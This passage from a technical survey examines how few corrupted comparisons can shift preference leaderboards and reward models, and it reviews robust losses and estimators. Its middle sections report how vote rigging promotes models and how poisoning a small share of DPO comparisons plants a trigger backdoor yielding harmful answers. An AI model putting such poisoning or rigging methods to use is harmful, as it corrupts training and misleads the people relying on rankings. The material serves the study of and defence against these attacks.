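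A compromise is to weight each pair by the smaller of 1 and μ/‖h(a) − h(b)‖, which reduces the weight of distant pairs without raising that of close ones, including the near-duplicates. In this example, that raises the variance by only 3% and keeps the fitted weight at 0.99 with the extreme comparison. But it gives up the stronger updates on close pairs, where Xie and colleagues found most of NormBT's gains.

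## How few comparisons change a result in practice

The bounds for neural reward models are too loose to predict what a few bad comparisons would do. Researchers have measured the effect of bad comparisons directly for leaderboards and reward models. The two sets of figures are not interchangeable, because the order of a leaderboard changes abruptly when two scores cross, while a reward model usually changes gradually.

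### Deleting votes from a leaderboard

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to delete to change which model ranks first.

They cannot test every subset of votes, because the 57,477 votes in their Chatbot Arena data set form 1.65 billion pairs and far more larger subsets. Instead they use a shortcut called approximate maximum influence perturbation, which Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced in 2020. After fitting all the scores, they apply the dropping formula to each vote to estimate how much deleting it would narrow the gap between the leader and a challenger. They then delete the votes with the largest estimates and refit the scores exactly, so every change they report is real. They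 may still miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect, so their counts are upper limits on the number of deletions needed. The search takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

| Data set | Judge | Results deleted to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
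| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Lower places in the ranking can change even more easily. On Chatbot Arena, deleting one vote swaps the models in 10th and 11th place, and deleting another swaps those in 20th and 21st. On that platform, rankings from human judges are more fragile than rankings from language-model judges, but on MT-bench they are less fragile.

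MT-bench consists of 80 prepared questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and expert judges make its ranking more robust. MT-bench also compares only six models, so a near-tie at the top is less likely than it would be among several dozen.

Deleting a given share of the votes moves the gap between the top two scores by roughly the same amount in a small data set as in a large one. The percentages in the last column therefore mostly reflect the size of that gap, which chance alone can widen in a small data set. The tennis ranking's 2.2% is only six matches, so the ranking may be less sturdy than it looks.

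### Close scores and upsets

In both of the deleted Chatbot Arena votes, the second-place model, a preview version of GPT-4, lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to package Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it favoured the GPT-4 answer both times.

The search selects upsets because, by the dropping formula, the most surprising results have the largest effect, but deleting two upsets can only change the order of models that are almost tied. Suppose the runner-up has 4,000 votes, and p(1 − p) averages 0.2 over them. The total conductance of its votes is then 800. Deleting a loss that had a probability of 10% raises its score by about 0.9/800, and deleting two raises it by 0.0023. The runner-up therefore takes first place only if it was less than 0.0023 behind, meaning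 the leader's predicted chance of beating it was below 50.06%. The deletions can thus change which model ranks first while hardly changing the predicted results of future votes. The standard error of the runner-up's score is about 0.035, or 16 times as large as the shift.

Random deletions suggest that the real gap is similarly small. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the human Chatbot Arena votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it changed in 3. Deleting a random share s of the votes should shift the gap by about √s times its standard error, so both results imply a gap of only 6 to 7% of a standard error. On the other eight data sets, deleting a random 1% never changed the leader.

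To see how much the near-tie mattered, they removed every vote that involved the runner-up. It then took 38 deletions to change which model ranked first. With the second- to fifth-ranked models all removed, it took 63. Both numbers are still small, about 0.1% of the votes.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking. It gives each score an interval, calculated by resampling the votes, and places one model below another only if their intervals do not overlap, so several models can share first place. On Chatbot Arena, this set of top models is harder to change than the single leader, and changing it takes 29 deletions. On Search Arena, the set is easier to change, taking 25 deletions compared with 61 for the single leader. A few votes can move a model in or out of the top group if its interval barely overlaps or barely misses the leader's.

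### Adding dishonest votes

Someone who wants to promote a model usually cannot delete votes but can cast new ones. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this offline in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes, roughly 0.02% of the total, can improve a model's rank. In one simulation, such votes raised Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised it by one.

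The number of votes depends on which votes one counts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) counts only votes on the promoted model. Its example is llama-13b, which ranked 129th with 2,443 votes.

| Places gained | Dishonest votes on the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 126 |
| 5 | 415 |
| 10 | 645 |
| 20 | 861 |
| 50 | 1,246 |

Raising the model by one place takes 126 votes, about 5% of the votes involving that model. Raising it by 50 places takes an average of only 25 votes per place, presumably because scores are closer together in the middle of the ranking than at the bottom.

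But any one model appears in only about 1% of the site's match-ups. According to Min and colleagues' account of the same study, a person who votes dishonestly only when the promoted model appears needs over 10,000 interactions with the site to move it up one place near the bottom of the ranking, and over 20,000 near the top. Min and colleagues' own figure is much lower because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores jointly, so votes between two other models can also raise the promoted model's rank.

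### Finding harmful comparisons in a reward model

For a reward model, the exact refit takes the most compute. A developer can retrain a few times but not once for every suspicious set of comparisons, so the developer has to rely more on the influence estimates.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, a different group from the authors of the vote-rigging study, applied such estimates to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They start from a small set of trusted comparisons and estimate how much each training comparison raises the loss on that set:

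influence of comparison i = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, g_i is the gradient for comparison i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value marks a comparison as harmful.

They trained the network with LoRA, which left 42 million adjustable weights, so H would have nearly two quadrillion entries, too many to store or invert. They approximate it with DataInf, which inverts a small matrix for each comparison and averages the inverses, instead of inverting the average. This needs only inner products between gradients. They compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 comparisons, the calculation takes about 11 hours instead of 29.

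Swapping the order of averaging and inverting can cause a large error. Suppose there is one weight, half the comparisons have a squared gradient of 0 and half have 2, and the method adds a damping constant of 0.1 to keep the inverses finite. The inverse of the average is 0.91, while the average of the inverses is 5.2. With one weight, this error rescales every influence equally and keeps their order, but with millions of weights it differs between directions and can change which comparisons look most harmful.

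They tested this on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers. The influence score separated flipped from untouched labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The AUC is the chance that a random flipped comparison scores higher than a random untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Other scoring methods reached an AUC of about 0.6.

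When errors are rare, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 can still flag mostly unflipped labels. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 984 flipped labels would also flag about 1,640 unflipped ones, which is more than three quarters of all the labels flagged.

The method does better at the top of the list. In the original data, with no artificial flips, human reviewers checked the 100 comparisons scored as most harmful and judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong. The scores are therefore a good guide to which labels a person should check first, but automatically flipping all of the top 100 would introduce almost as many errors as it corrected.

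The scores also depend heavily on the trusted set. Fifty comparisons are enough if they resemble the training data. With trusted comparisons from another data set, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62.

### Pruning and retraining

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, retrained the reward model after removing the comparisons that looked harmful. They used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the public TL;DR data set. To save computation, they left out the texts being summarized. They estimated influence on 100 validation pairs with the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g step by step without building H.

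Removing the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain of any share tested. The gain is not statistically significant, because the test set had 1,000 pairs and at accuracies around 60% the standard error of one such measurement is about 1.5 percentage points.

They also ranked the comparisons by gradient similarity, which leaves out H. Removing the most harmful comparisons by this ranking worked no better than removing random ones. Yet the two rankings overlapped strongly on the worst comparisons, so removing the worst by either ranking should have had similar effects. Noise may explain part of the discrepancy.

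Gradient similarity, the simpler method, was better than influence at finding the comparisons that helped the model most. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

### Flipping labels at random

Several groups have measured the damage without influence estimates by corrupting labels and retraining. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in the Anthropic data and trained reward models on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion). According to a fitted curve, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy was much less sensitive. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy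 stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this contrast. If each label flips with probability η, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). For any η below one half, the better response still wins most comparisons. With unlimited data, the fit would keep every pair in the right order and only shrink the gaps. A gap of g halves when

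η = (1 − tanh²(g/4))/4,

which is 20% for a gap of 2, about 10% for a gap of 4, and never more than 25%. DeBERTa's figure lies within this range. Gemma's lies above the ceiling, so that network did not behave like a fully converged fit to unlimited data.

Shrinking the gaps between rewards does little harm by itself. Halving every reward has the same effect on the language model as doubling the penalty weight β, which a developer can adjust. Errors in the order of responses are worse. Wu tested for them by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the answer that each corrupted reward model scored highest, which depends only on the order of the scores. The reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected answers lower as corruption increased, and with 50% of labels flipped they were no better than random picks.

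The corrupted models' scores for the candidates they selected still rose with the number of candidates. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32 under any scoring function, even a meaningless one, so the rise is not evidence of quality.

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps almost destroyed the signal, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. A Bradley-Terry fit with fixed features does the opposite. For example, if there is one feature with a true weight of 1, and the feature differences are spread evenly between 0 and 4, flipping the closest 30% of pairs reduces the fitted weight to 0.81, while flipping the clearest 30% reduces it to about −0.10. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of what the model learns. This cannot be true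 with fixed features, so if Wu is right, the effect must come from how the networks learn their features.

### Flipping chosen labels

An attacker can select which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. In an early test, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*) flipped selected labels to make a safety reward model built on LLaMA-7B favour particular target responses. They succeeded almost every time by flipping 0.3% of the data, or about 90 of 30,000 comparisons, but ran the experiment only once because of the resources it required. In their tests on robot control, video games and product recommendations, they often needed to flip between 1 and 10% of the data.

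These percentages are far below those in the random experiments partly because the goal is narrower. A reward model can favour a few target responses and still rank nearly everything else correctly. The kernel example with bad items of a new type was similar because no clean data contradicted them.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of corrupting chosen comparisons and random ones. They trained three seven-billion-parameter language models by direct preference optimisation on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models give harmful answers to any prompt containing a trigger. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives its ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

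| Share of comparisons corrupted | Random choice | Deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 chosen comparisons, or 0.5%, did as much damage as eight times as many random ones. At 0.1% the choice made no difference.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more corrupted data. The attacker had to choose and flip 25% of the comparisons to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that a fixed trigger makes a model much easier to corrupt. The trigger never appears in the clean prompts, so no clean comparison counteracts what the model learns about it.

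Learning the corrupted labels does not always change what a model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the researchers corrupted 10% of the pairs in another experiment with direct preference optimisation. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the corrupted training pairs, but produced such responses to new prompts much less often. Direct preference optimisation rewards a model for ranking one response above another, which the model can do while rarely writing either.

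The percentages also do not transfer easily between data sets, because the effect of bad examples depends on the clean data around them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this dependence for fine-tuning in *Homeopathic Learning*.

### Influence estimates in neural networks

The leaderboard results depend on a convex loss, one parameter per model and an exact refit. For a strictly convex loss at its minimum, the influence formula is a fast way to approximate retraining without one example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), citing 2022 work by Bae and colleagues, notes that the formula approximates something else in a neural network. It roughly estimates how the network's weights would move if the developer changed one example's weight in the loss and continued training from the trained network, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and outputs. Retraining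 from scratch can give a quite different result.

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists three causes of the mismatch, drawn from the same work: the random starting weights can affect the result more than the data do, the damping constant acts as an extra penalty, and developers usually stop training before it converges. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) adds that H has no inverse in a neural network, so the classical formula does not strictly apply without damping.

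A very small network shows how these problems interact. Let the reward be r = uvx, with two weights u and v and one feature x. Only the product uv affects the reward, so raising u and lowering v to compensate changes nothing, and H is zero in that direction. Damping makes H invertible again, but the estimated change in uv is then too small. It is the true change multiplied by

c(u² + v²) / (c(u² + v²) + λ),

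where c is the curvature of the loss in uv and λ is the damping constant. Take c = 0.01 and λ = 0.01. With u = v = 1, the estimate is 67% of the true change. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, it is 99%. Both networks give identical rewards, and a developer might get either one depending on the starting weights.

*MAGIC* (2025) attributes more of the error to how influence is computed. First-order estimates are nearly perfect in convex problems, where the influence function has a simple formula, but most methods have to approximate that function in large networks, and their predictions are much weaker. Better computation may therefore recover part of the lost accuracy. The size of the error is unknown for reward models. Min, Lee and colleagues say that an exact calculation for comparison is infeasible, and they judge their estimates by how well they find flipped labels.

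### The effect of a group

The usual way to estimate the effect of a group of comparisons is to add up their individual influences. This works for two votes among 57,477, but it fails when the group is large or its comparisons are similar to each other.

In the earlier example, 100 annotators split 75 to 25 in favour of a. The formula predicts that dropping one vote for b widens the gap by 0.04, so dropping 20 should widen it by 0.80. The exact change is log(75/5) − log(75/25), or 1.61. The estimate is too low because each remaining vote for b matters more as others are dropped, while multiplying 0.04 by 20 treats every vote as having the same effect.

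Similar bad comparisons can also hide each other, which statisticians call masking. In the earlier example, one mislabelled comparison with a feature difference of 1,000 reduced the fitted weight from 1 to about −0.001, despite 1,000 clean comparisons. With two such comparisons, the weight is −0.002. Dropping either one moves it only to −0.001, so each looks harmless, but dropping both restores it to 1. The formula predicts a change of about 0.001 for dropping the pair, which is nearly 900 times too small. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that masking could make their search miss influential sets of votes, so a leaderboard that passes their test may still be fragile.

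Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, summed the influences of individual examples to predict a group's effect, then checked the predictions by retraining. They used six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, and deliberately chose groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was strong on simple digit recognition but close to zero in the harder cases.

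They improve the estimate by adding a term for each pair of examples, based on the curvature of the quantity being predicted, such as held-out loss. The term measures how much two examples push this quantity in similar directions, and it raised the correlation by up to 0.67. It would not help with a leaderboard, because the gap between two scores is linear in the fitted parameters, so its curvature is zero and the term vanishes. In the two examples above, the error comes entirely from changes in the fit.

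The same problem affects the choice of training data for language models. For each of seven tests, Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to train Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the best individual influences gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. On a school mathematics test, the scores were 19.4 and 46.8. In smaller experiments, where they could examine the selections, nearly all the top examples were of a few kinds. Adding the pairwise term, which discounts examples similar to those already chosen, raised the average on the seven tests to 66.9.

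## Losses and estimators that limit corrupted comparisons

A single comparison moves a Bradley-Terry fit by about H⁻¹(y − p)(φ(a) − φ(b))/n. Most proposals for limiting the damage from a bad comparison shrink one of the factors in this formula. Some losses shrink the label term, y − p, when the model gave the label a low probability. Weighting schemes from classical statistics give less weight to comparisons with large feature differences. Other methods replace the average over comparisons with a kind of median. All of these methods also change how the model learns from uncorrupted comparisons, and in the examples below this does the most harm with the loss that most completely suppresses low-probability labels.

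### Losses that discount surprising labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) defines a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new language model to its probability under the starting model. The loss on a comparison is −log σ(g), where g is the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other response.

The gradient of this loss is proportional to σ(−g) times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The factor σ(−g) is the size of the label part, and the gradient difference replaces the feature difference. If someone flips the label on a pair that the model ranks correctly and confidently, g is large and negative, so σ(−g) is close to 1.

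In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) ask whether the influence of such a flip falls to zero as g goes to −∞. Statisticians call an estimator with this property redescending. The table lists DPO, four existing variants and Hölder-DPO, which the paper introduces. The symbol c is the share of labels that the developer assumes to be wrong. cDPO treats every label as correct with probability 1 − c. rDPO combines the losses for the recorded and the reversed label so that random flips cancel on average. IPO uses a squared loss. Dr. DPO gives more weight to comparisons that the model already fits, and β′ controls how much more.

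| Loss | Size of the label part at gap g | Limit as g goes to −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−g) | 1 |
| cDPO | (1 − c)σ(−g) − cσ(g) | 1 − c |
| rDPO | ((1 − c)σ(−g) + cσ(g)) / (1 − 2c) | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) |
| IPO | (½ − g)/β | infinite |
| Dr. DPO | σ(g)^(1/β′) σ(−g), rescaled | 1 according to the paper |
| Hölder-DPO | σ(g)^γ σ(−g) | 0 |

The paper prints a plus sign in the cDPO formula, but the limit is the same. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that none of the five existing losses is redescending.

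For Dr. DPO this seems to be wrong. The rescaling divides each comparison's weight by the average of σ(g)^(1/β′). The proof takes that average over the flipped comparisons alone, so a tiny numerator is divided by an equally tiny denominator. In the loss, the average runs over the whole data set, which is almost entirely clean when ε is close to zero. The denominator is then the same positive number for all comparisons and isn't tiny, so the weight of a flipped comparison does go to zero. Dr. DPO has the same weight as Hölder-DPO with γ = 1/β′.

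A loss can correct for random flips without redescending. If honest annotators split 75 to 25 and random errors then reverse a tenth of all labels, the recorded labels split 70 to 30. With the flip rate c set to 0.1, rDPO fits a probability of 0.75 to these labels, which matches the honest split. But the developer has to know c, and the correction fails if someone chooses which labels to flip.

DPO fits the model to the data by minimizing Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes giving any recorded label a tiny probability. In Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with the density power divergence, which penalizes this less. This multiplies each comparison's pull by σ(g)^γ, where σ(g) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With γ = 2, the value in their main experiments, a flipped comparison has the following weights.

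| Gap g for the recorded label | DPO weight | Extra factor σ(g)² | Hölder-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

Under DPO, a flipped comparison at g = −6 pulls twice as hard as a comparison about which the model is undecided. Under Hölder-DPO, it pulls about 1/20,000 as hard as an undecided comparison. But a flip at g = −1 still has 42% of the pull of an undecided comparison, so an attacker who knew the developer used Hölder-DPO would flip close pairs instead of clear ones.

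The proof that Hölder-DPO redescends assumes that the gradient of any response's log-probability has length at most a constant C. This is the bounded-feature condition again, and it raises the same difficulty when the whole network is trained.

The assumption matters because the extra factor depends only on g, and two responses can differ greatly in ways that leave g unchanged. In a linear model with weights w, for example, if the feature difference x is at right angles to w, then g = w·x is zero however long x is. The extra factor stays at 0.25, and the comparison's pull grows in proportion to the length of x. The loss therefore gives little protection against an injected pair that differs in a feature that has had no weight in the model so far.

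### Detecting flipped labels with Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues first trained GPT2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons that a sentiment classifier had labelled. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO gave the highest average reward at every noise level, and its reward fell only slightly as the noise increased.

They then trained two larger models on multilingual dialogues with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won.

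| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO came second for both models, which is at least consistent with the argument that it redescends too.

After training, the most suspect comparisons are those whose recorded labels the model gives the lowest probability σ(g). Unlike the influence estimates of the previous section, this score requires no trusted comparisons or gradients. Fujisawa and colleagues also derive a formula for estimating the share of labels that are wrong. On the film reviews, the estimate was accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped, then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the estimate was 24%, and 93% of the flagged comparisons had actually been flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but reduced the precision to 83%.

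On a dialogue data set whose preferred answers came largely from GPT-4, the method detected flipped labels almost perfectly. That test may have been easy, because a difference in style could be enough to tell the two answers apart. On Anthropic's original helpfulness and harmlessness data, with no added flips, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the comparisons it flagged improved results with every loss tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data.

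But the 25% may include a good deal of honest disagreement. The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues actually train with is

−(1 + γ)σ(g)^γ + γσ(g)^(1+γ).

In the earlier example, 100 annotators split 75 to 25 in favour of a. With γ = 1, this loss is the squared error (1 − σ(g))² minus a constant, and the best gap is 1.10, the same as under the Bradley-Terry loss. With γ = 2, the loss is −S for each vote for a and −(1 − S) for each vote for b, where S = 3σ(g)² − 2σ(g)³ and g is now the gap in favour of a. The average loss is −0.25 − 0.5S. Since S rises steadily towards 1 as g grows, the best gap is infinite, and the model predicts a with probability 1, as it would for any majority in favour of a.

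The formula for the share of wrong labels has the same problem. Once the model assigns probability 1 to a being better, the formula counts all 25 dissenting votes as contamination, although no one made a mistake. In practice training stops long before gaps become infinite, and in the film-review experiment the classifier always gave the same pair the same label, so the majority was always right. Human annotators, however, do disagree. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the comparisons that their method had removed from the Anthropic data, they found many in which both responses helped with a harmful request that a model should refuse, so neither ranking was clearly an error.

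### Explicit outlier terms

R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024), models corruption by giving each comparison i its own adjustment δ_i. The probability of the recorded label becomes σ(g_i + δ_i), where g_i is the reward difference in favor of that label. A positive δ_i can account for a surprising label without changing the rewards. Without a penalty, the adjustments could account for every label, so R3M adds a penalty λ|δ_i| for each one, which keeps most of them at exactly zero.

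For a given gap, the best adjustment is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0).

Whenever δ is positive, the adjusted gap is log(1/λ − 1), at which the label part equals λ. R3M therefore replaces the label part σ(−g) with the smaller of σ(−g) and λ. With λ = 0.5, flips at gaps of −1, −3 and −6 all pull with a strength of 0.5. This caps influence at a lower level than DPO does, but the influence does not redescend towards zero as the gap becomes more negative. The loss stays convex because it follows the logistic curve until the label part reaches λ and then continues in a straight line. With fixed features, an optimiser therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

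R3M also exaggerates majorities, though less than Hölder-DPO. With λ = 0.5, the 75–25 record produces a gap of log 5, or 1.61, instead of 1.10.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that when every response has its own score, the squared error is at most of order (s + m)/n, where m is the number of responses and s of the n comparisons are corrupted. This is the same order as with clean data as long as s is no larger than m. With 1,000 responses and 100,000 comparisons, that allows about 1,000 corrupted comparisons, or 1%. The bound assumes that the true adjustments stay below a fixed size, and its constant grows exponentially with that size.

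The theorem for R3M sets the penalty weight to 1/n in an objective where each comparison's loss also has weight 1/n, which amounts to λ = 1 in the notation above. Since σ(−g) never exceeds 1, every fitted adjustment is then zero and the estimator is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The theorem therefore shows that the ordinary fit is robust to a small number of limited corruptions, but not that R3M improves on that fit or identifies the outliers.

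The case for R3M is therefore mostly experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on labels with three kinds of error: random mistakes on close pairs, short-sighted judgements that overweight the end of a movement, and flips of the clearest pairs. R3M had a higher average return than the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings, although the results often overlapped across random seeds. Both did badly with the heaviest flipping of clear pairs. On one task, R3M reached 21% of the return available with the true reward, and the ordinary loss reached 9%.

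For language models, they added the adjustments to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on unmodified human data. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 800 prompts. R3M won 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for plain DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Filtering out low-confidence comparisons and retraining, which takes twice as much compute, did slightly better than R3M on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogues (55.1%).

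R3M gave a positive adjustment to 10.8% of the summary comparisons but only 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons. The dialogues come from the same Anthropic collection in which Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Both methods' figures depend on a tuning value (λ for R3M, γ for Hölder-DPO), so none of them directly measures how many labels are wrong.

### Weights on the feature difference

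Reducing the label part leaves the length of the feature difference x unchanged. Classical statistics has two standard remedies, Mallows weighting and Schweppe weighting.

A Mallows-type estimator multiplies each comparison's gradient by a weight that depends only on the features, such as the smaller of 1 and k/‖x‖. With this weight, no comparison can contribute a gradient with norm greater than k. The section on neural reward models ends with an example, the capped form of inverse-distance weighting.

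Schweppe-type estimators limit the product (y − p)x instead. A pair with a large feature difference still counts in full if the annotator chose the response with the higher predicted probability, and only upsets are downweighted. This seems to waste less data, but without a correction it biases the fitted weight. Take a pair with feature difference 2 and a true weight of 1, so that the favourite wins with probability 0.88. Each expected result pulls the weight up by 0.24 and each upset pulls it down by 1.76, which balance on average. Limiting every pull to 1 weakens only the upsets, so the fitted weight rises above 1. In the earlier example, where half the comparisons have a feature difference of 0.5 and half have 2, it settles at 1.25, however much clean data the developer collects. Clipping each comparison's gradient separately has the same effect on a linear score layer.

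The usual correction subtracts the average pull to make the estimator unbiased again. Let the pull be A when the favourite wins and −B when it loses. These average to zero only if pA = (1 − p)B, so A = k(1 − p) and B = kp for some number k. With only two possible labels, the expected result and the upset must therefore have the same multiplier, which is 0.62 in the example. An estimator that stays unbiased under the Bradley-Terry model cannot discount the surprising label on a pair without discounting the expected label by the same factor. This is why R3M, and Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, overstate the gaps.

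Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, apply the density power divergence to logistic regression and obtain an estimator of the unbiased kind. Their estimating equation amounts to multiplying (y − p)x by

p^α(1 − p) + p(1 − p)^α,

where α plays the part of γ. At α = 0 the multiplier is 1 and the fit is the ordinary one. For positive α it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, equally for both labels. The divergence contains a sum over both possible labels, which Ghosh and Basu compute exactly. Hölder-DPO estimates the sum from the recorded labels alone and in general loses the symmetry.

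The multiplier falls exponentially as the model becomes more certain, while x grows only linearly, so the influence of an extreme pair goes to zero wherever w·x grows with x. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, prove a similar result for graded answers, such as "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the influence of an extreme observation does not fall to zero for such data, whichever curve links scores to probabilities. Replacing the logistic curve with one that has heavier tails can bound the influence, but a constant amount remains. With the density power divergence, the influence does fall to zero for the logistic curve. The exception for feature differences at right angles to w still applies, because the model stays undecided on those pairs and the multiplier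 does not shrink.

All of these weights reduce precision somewhat on clean data. The next table uses the same example as before, with feature differences of 0.5 and 2, a true weight of 1 and a correct Bradley-Terry model. The last column gives the additional comparisons a developer would need to match the precision of the ordinary fit.

| Method | Fitted weight with unlimited clean data | Additional comparisons |
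|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 1 | – |
| Mallows weight, k = 1.25 | 1 | 3% |
| Schweppe limit of 1, corrected | 1 | 4% |
| Density power divergence, α = 0.5 | 1 | 4% |
| Density power divergence, α = 1 | 1 | 12% |
| Clipping at 1, uncorrected | 1.25 | – |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.36 | – |
| Hölder-DPO loss, γ = 2 | infinite | – |

The figures for the density power divergence come from Ghosh and Basu's variance formula, which is inconsistent with the efficiencies they tabulate for logistic regression. The number of extra comparisons needed depends heavily on the data. If the feature differences are 1 and 4 instead, the developer needs 45% more comparisons at α = 0.5 and 93% more at α = 1, because the estimator gives almost no weight to the pairs with a difference of 4, which carry more than half of the information.

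### Medians of block averages

A median-of-means estimator replaces the average over comparisons, whereas the methods so far change what goes into it. It splits the data into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the results. One extreme value can ruin the average of its own block but not the median. However, the estimate is less precise than the overall average, with about 57% higher variance for many blocks of clean data.

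This works directly for a list of independent comparisons, but it needs more care when the learner forms its own pairs, as Christmann and Zhou's does. With 1,000 items, each item is in 999 of the 499,500 pairs. If we deal the pairs at random into 25 blocks, a single corrupted item appears in about 40 pairs in every block, so it contaminates all the blocks and taking the median gives no protection.

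The solution is to split the items into 25 blocks of 40 first and form pairs only within blocks. One bad item then affects only one block, and the median across blocks stays bounded as long as no more than 12 blocks contain a bad item. This uses only 19,500 pairs, or 4% of the total, but it loses less precision than that suggests because the discarded pairs reuse the same 1,000 items.

Joly and Lugosi studied estimators that keep more of the pairs by combining items from different blocks. With 25 blocks, there are 300 ways to choose two, and each choice gives one average. If seven blocks contain bad items, 153 of the 300 averages are clean, so their median stays within the range of the clean ones. With eight bad blocks, only 136 averages are clean, which is less than half. The limit is a little under 30% of the blocks, the same as the Hodges-Lehmann estimator's limit for bad observations.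 Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail later developed versions that draw the blocks at random.

For a reward model, related records should stay in the same block. If an annotator's ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons, all six belong in one block. The same reasoning suggests keeping all of an annotator's comparisons together.

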